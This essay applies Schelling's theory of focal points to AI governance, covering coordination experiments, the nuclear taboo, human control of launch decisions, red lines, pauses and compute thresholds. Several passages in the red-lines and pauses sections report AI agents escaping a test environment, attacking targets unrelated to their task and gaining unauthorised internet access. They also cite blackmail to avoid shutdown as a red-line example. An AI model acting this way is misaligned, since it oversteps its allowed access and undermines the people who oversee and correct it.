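# Schelling points in AI governance and strategy

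## Schelling's theory of focal points and its use on nuclear weapons

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to see it as the obvious choice. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in 1960, and in 2005 he shared the Nobel prize in economics for his work on conflict and cooperation. His interest was largely military. Enemies at war can seldom negotiate and have little reason to believe each other when they do, yet they sometimes keep to the same limits. Schelling wanted to know how they arrive at those limits.

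AI governance has a version of this problem. Governments and companies competing to build powerful AI struggle to negotiate limits and to trust each other, so people who want limits look for ones that every party would recognise with little discussion. Candidates include red lines on AI development, thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, and the rule that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons. The rule on nuclear weapons is closest to Schelling's own subject.

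### Coordination games and salience

Suppose two people, A and B, are in separate rooms and must each name heads or tails. Each wins $10 if they name the same side. In each cell below, A's prize comes first and B's second.

| | B names heads | B names tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A names heads** | $10, $10 | $0, $0 |
| **A names tails** | $0, $0 | $10, $10 |

This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other and more than one match is possible. Both matches are equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. The players can't use the payoffs to choose between them, because the table stays the same if "heads" and "tails" are swapped throughout. Any argument for heads based on the money is equally an argument for tails. Players who looked only at the money might as well toss a coin, and they would match half the time.

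People do better than that because heads is salient, meaning that it stands out for reasons other than the payoffs. Here it stands out because it comes first in the phrase "heads or tails". But A can't rely on noticing this alone. A should name heads only if B will, and B will only if B expects A to, and so on. The prominence of heads therefore has to be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

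In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When asked to pick heads or tails, 36 people picked heads and 6 picked tails, so two of them paired at random would have matched about three quarters of the time. When people could write down any positive number, two fifths wrote 1. In his best-known puzzle, people had to meet a stranger in New York City without being given a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

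Many of those respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, where Schelling taught. He told *Region Focus* (2005), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that students there in the 1950s often met their dates in New York, and that their trains all came in to Grand Central. When he put the question to students half a century later, they almost never chose Grand Central, which suggests that the obvious answer depends on the people involved and the period.

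Which place becomes a focal point also depends on what else is on the map. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and told them to find each other. Eleven went to the house and met. The four who went to a crossroads each chose a different one. On maps with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. A house may be more striking than a crossroads, but it is a poor meeting place when the map has several houses.

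### When the parties want different things

Schelling thought focal points would also work between rival states, because a party that dislikes the obvious option may still prefer it to no agreement. To the heads-or-tails game, in which the players had no conflict of interest, he added unequal prizes. A match on heads paid A $3 and B $2, while a match on tails paid A $2 and B $3. Heads was still the most common choice, picked by 16 of 22 people in A's position and 15 of 22 in B's, although B would earn more from a match on tails. Schelling stressed that they did better than chance, but he did not dwell on how far coordination had fallen. A random pair from this group would have matched about 58 per cent of the time, well below the rate with equal prizes.

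Nearly fifty years later, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008) tested the same point under better control in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Two players each chose between options labelled X and Y, and earned money only if their choices matched. When matching on either option paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, which gives an expected matching rate of 64 per cent. The experimenters then made the payoffs unequal, so that one player would get $5 and the other more, with X favouring one player and Y the other. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report that the matching rate was 38 per cent when the larger prize was $5.10, 46 per cent when it was $6 and 47 per cent when it was $10.

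All three figures fall below the 50 per cent that coin-tossing would give. The $5.10 result is the strangest, since only ten cents separated the two payoffs. If a share *p* of the players in one role and a share *q* of those in the other choose X, a random pair matches with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Overall, 52 per cent chose X in this version. Together with the match rate, this implies that roughly a quarter of the players whom X favoured chose it, as did three quarters of the others. Most players in each role therefore chose the option that favoured their partner, and often failed to match. With $6 or $10 at stake, most players instead chose the option that was better for themselves, which also led to mismatches. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (2019) points out that a payoff difference of two per cent was enough to make people match less often than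 they would have by choosing at random.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes help people coordinate on a focal point when the players' payoffs are equal, but make no difference when they are unequal. Their largest prizes were only three times the ordinary ones, though, far below the stakes of a war.

Schelling's idea fares better in experiments that resemble bargaining. In one design, which Isoni and colleagues review at length, two players see a grid with a base for each of them and two discs worth money. Each player secretly claims one or both discs. If they claim different discs, both keep what they claimed, but if they both claim the same disc, both get nothing. In some games one disc lies near each base, which suggests an obvious division. In others, closeness doesn't suggest a division. The table shows the share of the available money that players could expect to collect.

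| Values of the two discs | With the closeness cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Here the cue still works when the players' interests conflict, but its effect weakens as the conflict grows, and by the last row the difference is no longer statistically significant. It is not settled why closeness works under conflict when the letter X failed. One plausible reason is that closeness links a disc to a claimant, much as a river links territory to the army on its bank, while X has nothing to do with either player.

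Isoni and colleagues also looked for the cause of the damage. In one game, the same player earned more wherever the two met, so the payoffs were unequal but there was no conflict over where to meet. People agreed more often in this game than when each player preferred a different outcome. Conflict of interest was the main cause, and unfairness a lesser one. Players also followed the cue less when they did not know what the discs were worth to the other player.

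Two further results matter for diplomacy. In an experiment by Russell Cooper and others, described by Isoni and colleagues, players reached the outcome that favoured one particular player in 19 per cent of cases. When that player could first send a non-binding message about which option he or she meant to choose, the figure rose to 96 per cent. A public statement can create a focal point even if it binds nobody. But when both sides could bargain openly for 90 seconds, they cared first about leaving no money unclaimed and then about equality, and the cue decided only who got the larger share of what remained. The cue therefore played a smaller role in open negotiation than Schelling had expected.

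### Limits in war

Schelling's account of limited war starts from an experiment with a map. He asked people to imagine commanding one of two forces, each wanting as much ground as possible without a clash, and to draw the line their troops should occupy. About two thirds on each side drew it along the river. Of the 56 possible pairings among those who drew other lines, only one succeeded.

He argued from this that a limit set without negotiation has to differ in kind from its alternatives. If a commander falls back to a river, the enemy can expect him to stand there, but if he falls back a mile beyond it, the enemy has no reason to think he won't go another mile. Schelling made the same point about haggling. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold, but one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep conceding.

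Schelling's clearest example was poison gas, which armies did not use in the Second World War. He judged this restraint largely tacit. He listed other rules that the two sides might have preferred, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some might have been fairer or more sensible, but each raises questions about how much gas, where and in what circumstances, and enemies who cannot talk have no way to settle on the same answers. A rule of "no gas" avoids these questions. Fear of retaliation can explain why both sides wanted a limit but not why the limit was zero, which a focal point does explain.

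Schelling interpreted the Korean War in the same way. The fighting stayed on the peninsula, whose northern boundary was a river, and the United States did not use atomic weapons. He thought a rule limiting their size or targets would have been much harder to keep, because no particular size or target would have been obvious to both sides without discussion.

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) pointed out that by the end of the Eisenhower administration engineers could build nuclear weapons with less explosive force than the largest conventional bombs. If states had cared only about damage, a small nuclear shell fired at ships far out at sea should have been acceptable, and some military planners thought so. Schelling thought it remained unacceptable because of a convention that everything nuclear is different from conventional weapons. People held to this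 convention partly by instinct and partly because they thought that, once anyone used a small nuclear weapon, there would be no natural place to stop.

Some American leaders recognized the convention against using nuclear weapons and wanted to end it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons false in 1953 and urged his colleagues to remove the taboo. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. The convention survived their objections. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. He treated the nineteen years without nuclear use as worth protecting, and each year of restraint had added to the reasons for continuing it.

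The same reasoning explains why people opposed even nuclear uses that looked harmless. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills by radiation with comparatively little blast, feared that its mildness would tempt armies to use it and so blur what they called the firebreak between nuclear and conventional arms. Arms controllers objected for similar reasons to digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Schelling also noticed that the Soviet Union tacitly kept to the limit. It officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing, a capability that would have been useless in any other kind of war.

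It is unclear how much the history of nuclear non-use shows about focal points, because it is a single case with several possible causes, including deterrence. Schelling himself was not sure whether to call it an achievement or good luck, and he doubted that American leaders held back in Korea in order to start a tradition. Public opinion is even less reassuring. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described to Americans an imagined war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would spare 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved, even of a strike that would kill two million civilians. Voters do not order launches, and survey respondents do not face the consequences of their answers. But if leaders have been counting on public revulsion to prevent nuclear use, they may not be able to rely on it.

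Schelling's cases and the experiments suggest four questions to put to any limit that someone proposes for AI.

1. **Does the line stand out to all the parties?** Grand Central worked for students in New Haven in the 1950s and for few people since.
2. **Does any nearby line stand out as much?** "No gas" had no rival, while every version of "some gas" had many.
3. **Can the parties see a breach?** A limit without a treaty lasts because each side can watch the other keep it. No government could hide a nuclear explosion on a battlefield.
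4. **How far do the parties' interests conflict?** In the laboratory, ten cents was sometimes enough to spoil a focal point.

### Human control of nuclear launch

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is the nearest thing to a Schelling point between the United States and China on AI.

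It was an easy sentence to agree on. "A human decides" is as simple as "no gas", while the alternatives, such as letting a machine decide only in retaliation or only when communications have failed, raise the same open-ended questions as "some gas". The line is also salient because of the older one. After six decades in which nuclear use was treated as a political decision of the highest order, it already seemed strange to leave that decision to anyone but a head of government. The two governments also had little to disagree about. A leader gives up no advantage he wants by promising to keep so important a decision for himself, and each has good reason to want a person in control of the other's arsenal. On the first, second and fourth questions, the line does about as well as any limit on AI could.

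Human control of nuclear decisions does badly on the third criterion because violations are hard to detect. If a state broke Schelling's taboo on using nuclear weapons, everyone would know at once. But nobody outside a nuclear command can see whether an officer or a program handles a given step in the chain, and no nuclear power lets its rivals inspect that chain. A state could give up human control years before anyone found out. This may not matter much while the two sides' interests coincide, because neither wants to cheat, but it would matter if one side came to believe that its missiles would not survive the minutes a human needs to decide.

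A more serious objection is that the line may be in the wrong place. Before a leader decides whether to launch, sensors detect something, analysts judge whether it is an attack, and staff prepare options. The leader then has perhaps a few minutes to choose among them. AI could do most of the work in every step before that choice without breaching the Lima formula. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The episode is usually told as an argument for human control, and it is one, but Petrov helped because he doubted the machine. An officer whose AI system had been right a thousand times would have less cause to doubt it, and a president reading its assessment would have less still. The human would remain in control but might only confirm the software's conclusion.

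A wider ban that kept AI out of nuclear command altogether would be the true counterpart of Schelling's "no gas". But governments want better warning, and a system that catches false alarms makes everyone safer, including the enemy. The ban would also lack the clear boundary that makes a limit hold, because ordinary software is hard to separate from AI. A partial rule that allowed AI in some parts of the system and barred it from others might be the wisest policy on its merits, but states would have to negotiate it in detail and could not expect to arrive at it tacitly.

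The United Nations ran into this difficulty in late 2025, when the General Assembly adopted, by a wide margin, a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it, which does not necessarily mean that either wants machines to launch missiles. The resolution covered the systems around a launch decision as well as the decision itself, and the nuclear powers have more to lose by accepting limits on those systems.

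The most recent statement between Washington and Beijing extends the line to major military operations. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding between them on CNBC. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that neither country should start a "major military operation" unless a human is "involved", and he counted the understanding among the major achievements of the trip. He added that it was unrelated to competition over AI, and defended the chip restrictions that his government had tightened that same week.

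Bessent's account does not mention nuclear weapons. The promise it describes covers far more than the Lima statement did, but it is a weaker focal point. "Major" is a matter of degree, unlike "nuclear", so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a drone attack on a single ship, or on ten, counts. "Involved" is also looser than "in control", since a person who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved. The two governments' interests also conflict more, because speed and numbers win conventional battles, and a navy that waits for a human may lose to one that does not. Bessent himself spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same interview, so a Chinese officer who wanted to keep to the agreement would have to guess which limit the Americans meant.

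## International red lines and pauses on AI development

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch covers a single decision, but most people who want limits on AI want them to cover far more. Some propose red lines, which are stated limits on what AI systems may do or on how companies may build or use them. Others propose a pause, which would stop or delay development altogether for a time.

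### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Call did not specify the lines, but its organisers gave examples in a separate FAQ. These included bans on AI systems launching nuclear weapons, passing themselves off as human, helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or copying and improving themselves without human approval.

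The organisers deliberately left the red lines unspecified. They expected governments to negotiate the lines later and a technical body to turn them into tests, which it would revise as the science advanced. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how this might work. Drafters would identify behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This method suits self-replication fairly well because it involves identifiable actions, but it suits "power-seeking" badly because a system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is also gaining power.

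One critic, in an online exchange with the organisers, argued that their examples hardly counted as red lines. The critic defined a red line as an identifiable threshold that triggers a drastic response when crossed. But people already used AI for mass surveillance and impersonation, and the line on weapons of mass destruction had arguably been crossed too. Models were also improving steadily on tests of self-replication, and no point stood out as a threshold. The critic then made up three more lines, against AI that threatens many people's jobs, spreads inaccurate statements or takes water from communities short of it, and said that these were terrible policies but looked just like the organisers' examples. People who signed a call for "red lines" might therefore have had very different things in mind, and would quarrel when they found out.

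The organiser who replied admitted there were grey areas but did not think they mattered so much. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, the limit might be one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe per year. That number is arbitrary and could have been ten times higher or lower, but the industries are safer for having a limit. If AI improves gradually, a natural stopping place may never appear, and governments will have to create one.

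The comparison with nuclear plants is a good answer where there is a regulator, because an operator will accept an arbitrary number if the regulator can shut the plant. No regulator has that authority over rival states, so a number would hold only if each side expected the other to treat it as the limit. Negotiation can produce that expectation, as a non-binding message did in Russell Cooper's experiment. But that message named a specific option, while the Global Call urged agreement without naming one.

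AI researchers are divided on red lines too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025: eleven current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine academics and five others. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees split over whether to set red lines for it, and even supporters saw difficulties. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A test score, for example, is easy to check but may be a poor guide to whether AI research is slipping out of human control. Others doubted that anyone could enforce a red line without intrusive surveillance, or feared that governments would draw one too early and block useful work, or too late to matter.

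A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Schelling might have said the same of the rule "no gas", which was cruder than the alternatives but easier to keep. Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. The interviews are more useful for the participants' reasoning than for how many held each view, because Field and colleagues invited a non-random group of 182 people and used an AI model to sort the participants' opinions into categories.

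### The calls of 2026

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on AI. He asked the countries that host AI development or supply it to agree on what the technology should never be permitted to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He considers AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off.

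Escape is a better candidate for a focal point than most of the Global Call's examples because it is close to a yes-or-no event, but it has already happened. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Armies could keep to "no gas" because neither side had yet used any. Governments could still agree to act on the next escape, but they would have to decide how to respond, and they would usually depend on the company to report it.

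Two weeks after Türk's speech, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The 22 initial signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. Nobody signed for the United States or China, where companies build nearly all of the leading models, or for Britain, France or India.

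The signatories asked companies to test models before release and to admit independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not name any thresholds, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. This probably made the text easier to sign, but it also means that two signatories could disagree about whether the same new model called for a meeting.

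Three days later, AI Safety Connect, a group that brings officials and AI researchers together, issued a statement calling for limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The UN then held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's transport and communications ministry said the summit's main message was that AI should be developed in a "human-centric and well-governed manner", with its benefits shared more evenly. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Stubb-Støre call. No government would object to that main message or could be caught breaking it. At the start of December, four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments still had not agreed on red lines.

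### "Shut it all down" or "if, then"

A pause seems to avoid the problem of choosing a line, because it would stop everyone where they are. The LessWrong post *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* makes this case for "shut it all down", the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt all research on smarter-than-human AI. As a policy spreads, people misremember it and companies lobby for exceptions. A short, absolute demand survives this because anyone who hears a garbled version can work out the original.

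The post contrasts it with "Shut it all down if we see evidence of unprompted deception and power-seeking". This version has free variables, terms that somebody still has to fill in, such as how much deception would count and who would judge the evidence. Each party will favour the answers that suit it, and people who thought they supported one policy will find they support several. A ban on training above a certain amount of computing power has the same defect until the number becomes well known, since nobody can explain why it shouldn't be ten times higher.

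The argument is close to Schelling's reason for thinking that "some gas" would fail, but the post is about how a large number of people can campaign for the same thing. Rivals also need to know what a limit forbids, and "shut it all down" has a free variable of its own in the word "it". A company could insist that its next model is not smarter than humans, or is smarter only at mathematics and programming. The slogan also leaves open when research could start again.

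It also has competitors that are just as short. The post lists "we must beat China", acceleration, and "only one org", under which a single organisation would do all the research. "We must beat China" tends to be self-fulfilling, since the more the United States acts on it, the more reason China has to race. The post favours "only one org" over a shutdown, on the grounds that fewer people would have to give up their money, status and work.

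Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI developer Anthropic, defended if-then commitments in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must have certain precautions in place or delay the model. People who think such a model is decades away lose little by agreeing, and people who expect it next year get the protection they want. This reduces the conflict of interest that makes a pause so hard to agree on, but someone has to define every capability that triggers a commitment.

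OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates the difficulty. In 2025, it committed the company to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of risk until the company had specified good enough safeguards. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical risk was that AI had cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI chose that fraction and also decides what counts as a generation.

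For cybersecurity, Critical meant a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that OpenAI launched a model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, in November 2026. The launch may have been consistent with OpenAI's rules if the company had the safeguards in place, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had kept its promise.

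OpenAI now proposes a moving cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold. Anthropic's promise to stop is more general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but a rival cannot predict when Amodei might change his mind about that.

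### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 pauses

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. GPT-4 was a sensible line because everyone in the industry knew it and no public model was better. No leading lab announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. One problem was that the line would have stopped OpenAI at once but let its competitors continue until they caught up.

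In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He questions what researchers would have done with the time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying their dangers would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been noticeably speeding up AI research, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task.

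In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement says that every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

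Schulman's phrase is accurate. Before July, a researcher at one company might have wanted to slow down and suspected that people at other companies did too, without knowing whether they suspected the same of her. A public list of names removes that uncertainty. But the signatories agreed only that they might need a way to slow down, and did not suggest when or by how much. The following month Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. They also had no equivalent of the race official who signals when to do so.

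OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). 第一财经 reports OpenAI's claim that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause was much closer to Karnofsky's idea than to a general shutdown, because a particular event triggered it and OpenAI resumed once it was satisfied with its own repairs.

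In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the time will go mainly towards protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed.

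The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will change very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that their model estimates a median delay of two to three days in dangerous capabilities, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has stopped one training run, but its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods.

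Lifland is more impressed by another of Amodei's proposals in the same essay, a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. The table gives the project's median estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe them throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses how uncertain these estimates are.

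| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei also uses the waiting period to address the difficulty of drawing a line on recursive self-improvement, which he points out is a spectrum. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, and at the far end a model might build its successor with no human involved. Every company crossed the simplest line, "no AI in AI research," long ago. A waiting period sets a date instead, which is easier to check. The number of days is not settled, and 14, 60 and 90 have all appeared in a single essay.

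Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States can't slow down for long enough on its own. He wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. His plan depends on the Chinese government being able to tell that the pause is real, and Anthropic's present delay is hard to judge from outside. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would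 have done anyway.

Other critics object to a company setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader most, which gives the others a reason to distrust the proposal even if Amodei is sincere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks Anthropic's theory that good practice at a leading company spreads to the rest. Anthropic has to race to stay in the lead, and he thinks rivals copy the racing along with the safety measures.

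The record so far gives that theory limited support. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. At the end of that month, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his own offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. But the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

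No rival has announced a delay to match Anthropic's. OpenAI's pause came two months earlier and followed a failure of its own. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI called for common limits and pointed to what it had already given up in September. Even a willing competitor would have trouble knowing what to match, because Anthropic's six-week delay applies to one training run on Anthropic's own schedule. For example, a company that planned to start its next run in March has nothing to postpone in December.

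## Compute thresholds and the verification of AI agreements

A numerical limit would be easier for rivals to match than Anthropic's six-week delay. Lawmakers have most often chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before a run starts, and more of it has generally produced more capable models.

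### Powers of ten

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, incident reports, security measures | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California's | Signed in December 2025 |
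| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | 10²⁴ | A ban on training | Proposal only |

The EU's compute threshold has the most enforcement power behind it. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut this, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold the same way. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

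Only the draft treaty would ban any training runs. The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the compute at which California starts to require documentation, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be monitored.

Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Powers of ten attract agreement, as 50 per cent does in haggling, because a drafter who proposed a number like 3 × 10²⁵ would have to justify it. Familiarity also helps. California and New York passed their laws after Donald Trump had revoked the order containing the 10²⁶ figure, and they could have picked any number, but they kept the one that everyone in the field already knew.

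Unlike "no gas", though, a round compute threshold has equally obvious alternatives close to it. Roundness rules out the numbers between powers of ten, but it gives no reason to prefer 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and each weakens the other. A company that dislikes the European threshold can point to the American one, which is ten times higher, and a campaigner who finds both too lax can ask for 10²⁴, which is just as round.

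A rule of thumb shows how a developer might treat the European line. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it. A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens therefore needs

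6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under 10²⁵. Another 11 per cent of training text would take it to the line. A developer who wanted to avoid the presumption could stop there and lose very little.

### A fixed line and a falling cost

A more serious problem is that developers can achieve more with the same number of operations every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or tenfold about every 15 months. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 3 × 10²⁴, two years later. A model with the capabilities that once required enough compute to cross the American threshold would then fall below the European one too.

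In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Most of them would therefore not count as frontier models under California's definition, although Anthropic remains covered if even one of its models exceeded that threshold.

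The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every chip cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out that the strongest Claude models used more. If one of those took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods have since cut the compute needed to a third, reproducing it would still take 10²⁶ operations. Those figures are guesses, but Nesov is right that a threshold only has to cover the models that can do serious harm.

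Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter, not a measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute works best for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should determine what happens next. On this view, regulators can update a threshold when it goes out of date. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

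That is a good answer for a regulator, whose companies have to accept the new number. It works less well between rival states, which would keep to the limit largely because it stays fixed. Once they move it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, each has to wonder where it will go next, and whichever side gains from the looser limit will dispute the evidence for tightening it. They could instead agree on a schedule, such as dividing the limit by ten every 15 months, which is nearly as easy to remember as a single number. But AI is now speeding up the research that reduces the compute needed for training, so a schedule that looks strict this year could be far too slow next year.

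### Limits on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by a different number, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training turn it into an assistant. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text that the model has not seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

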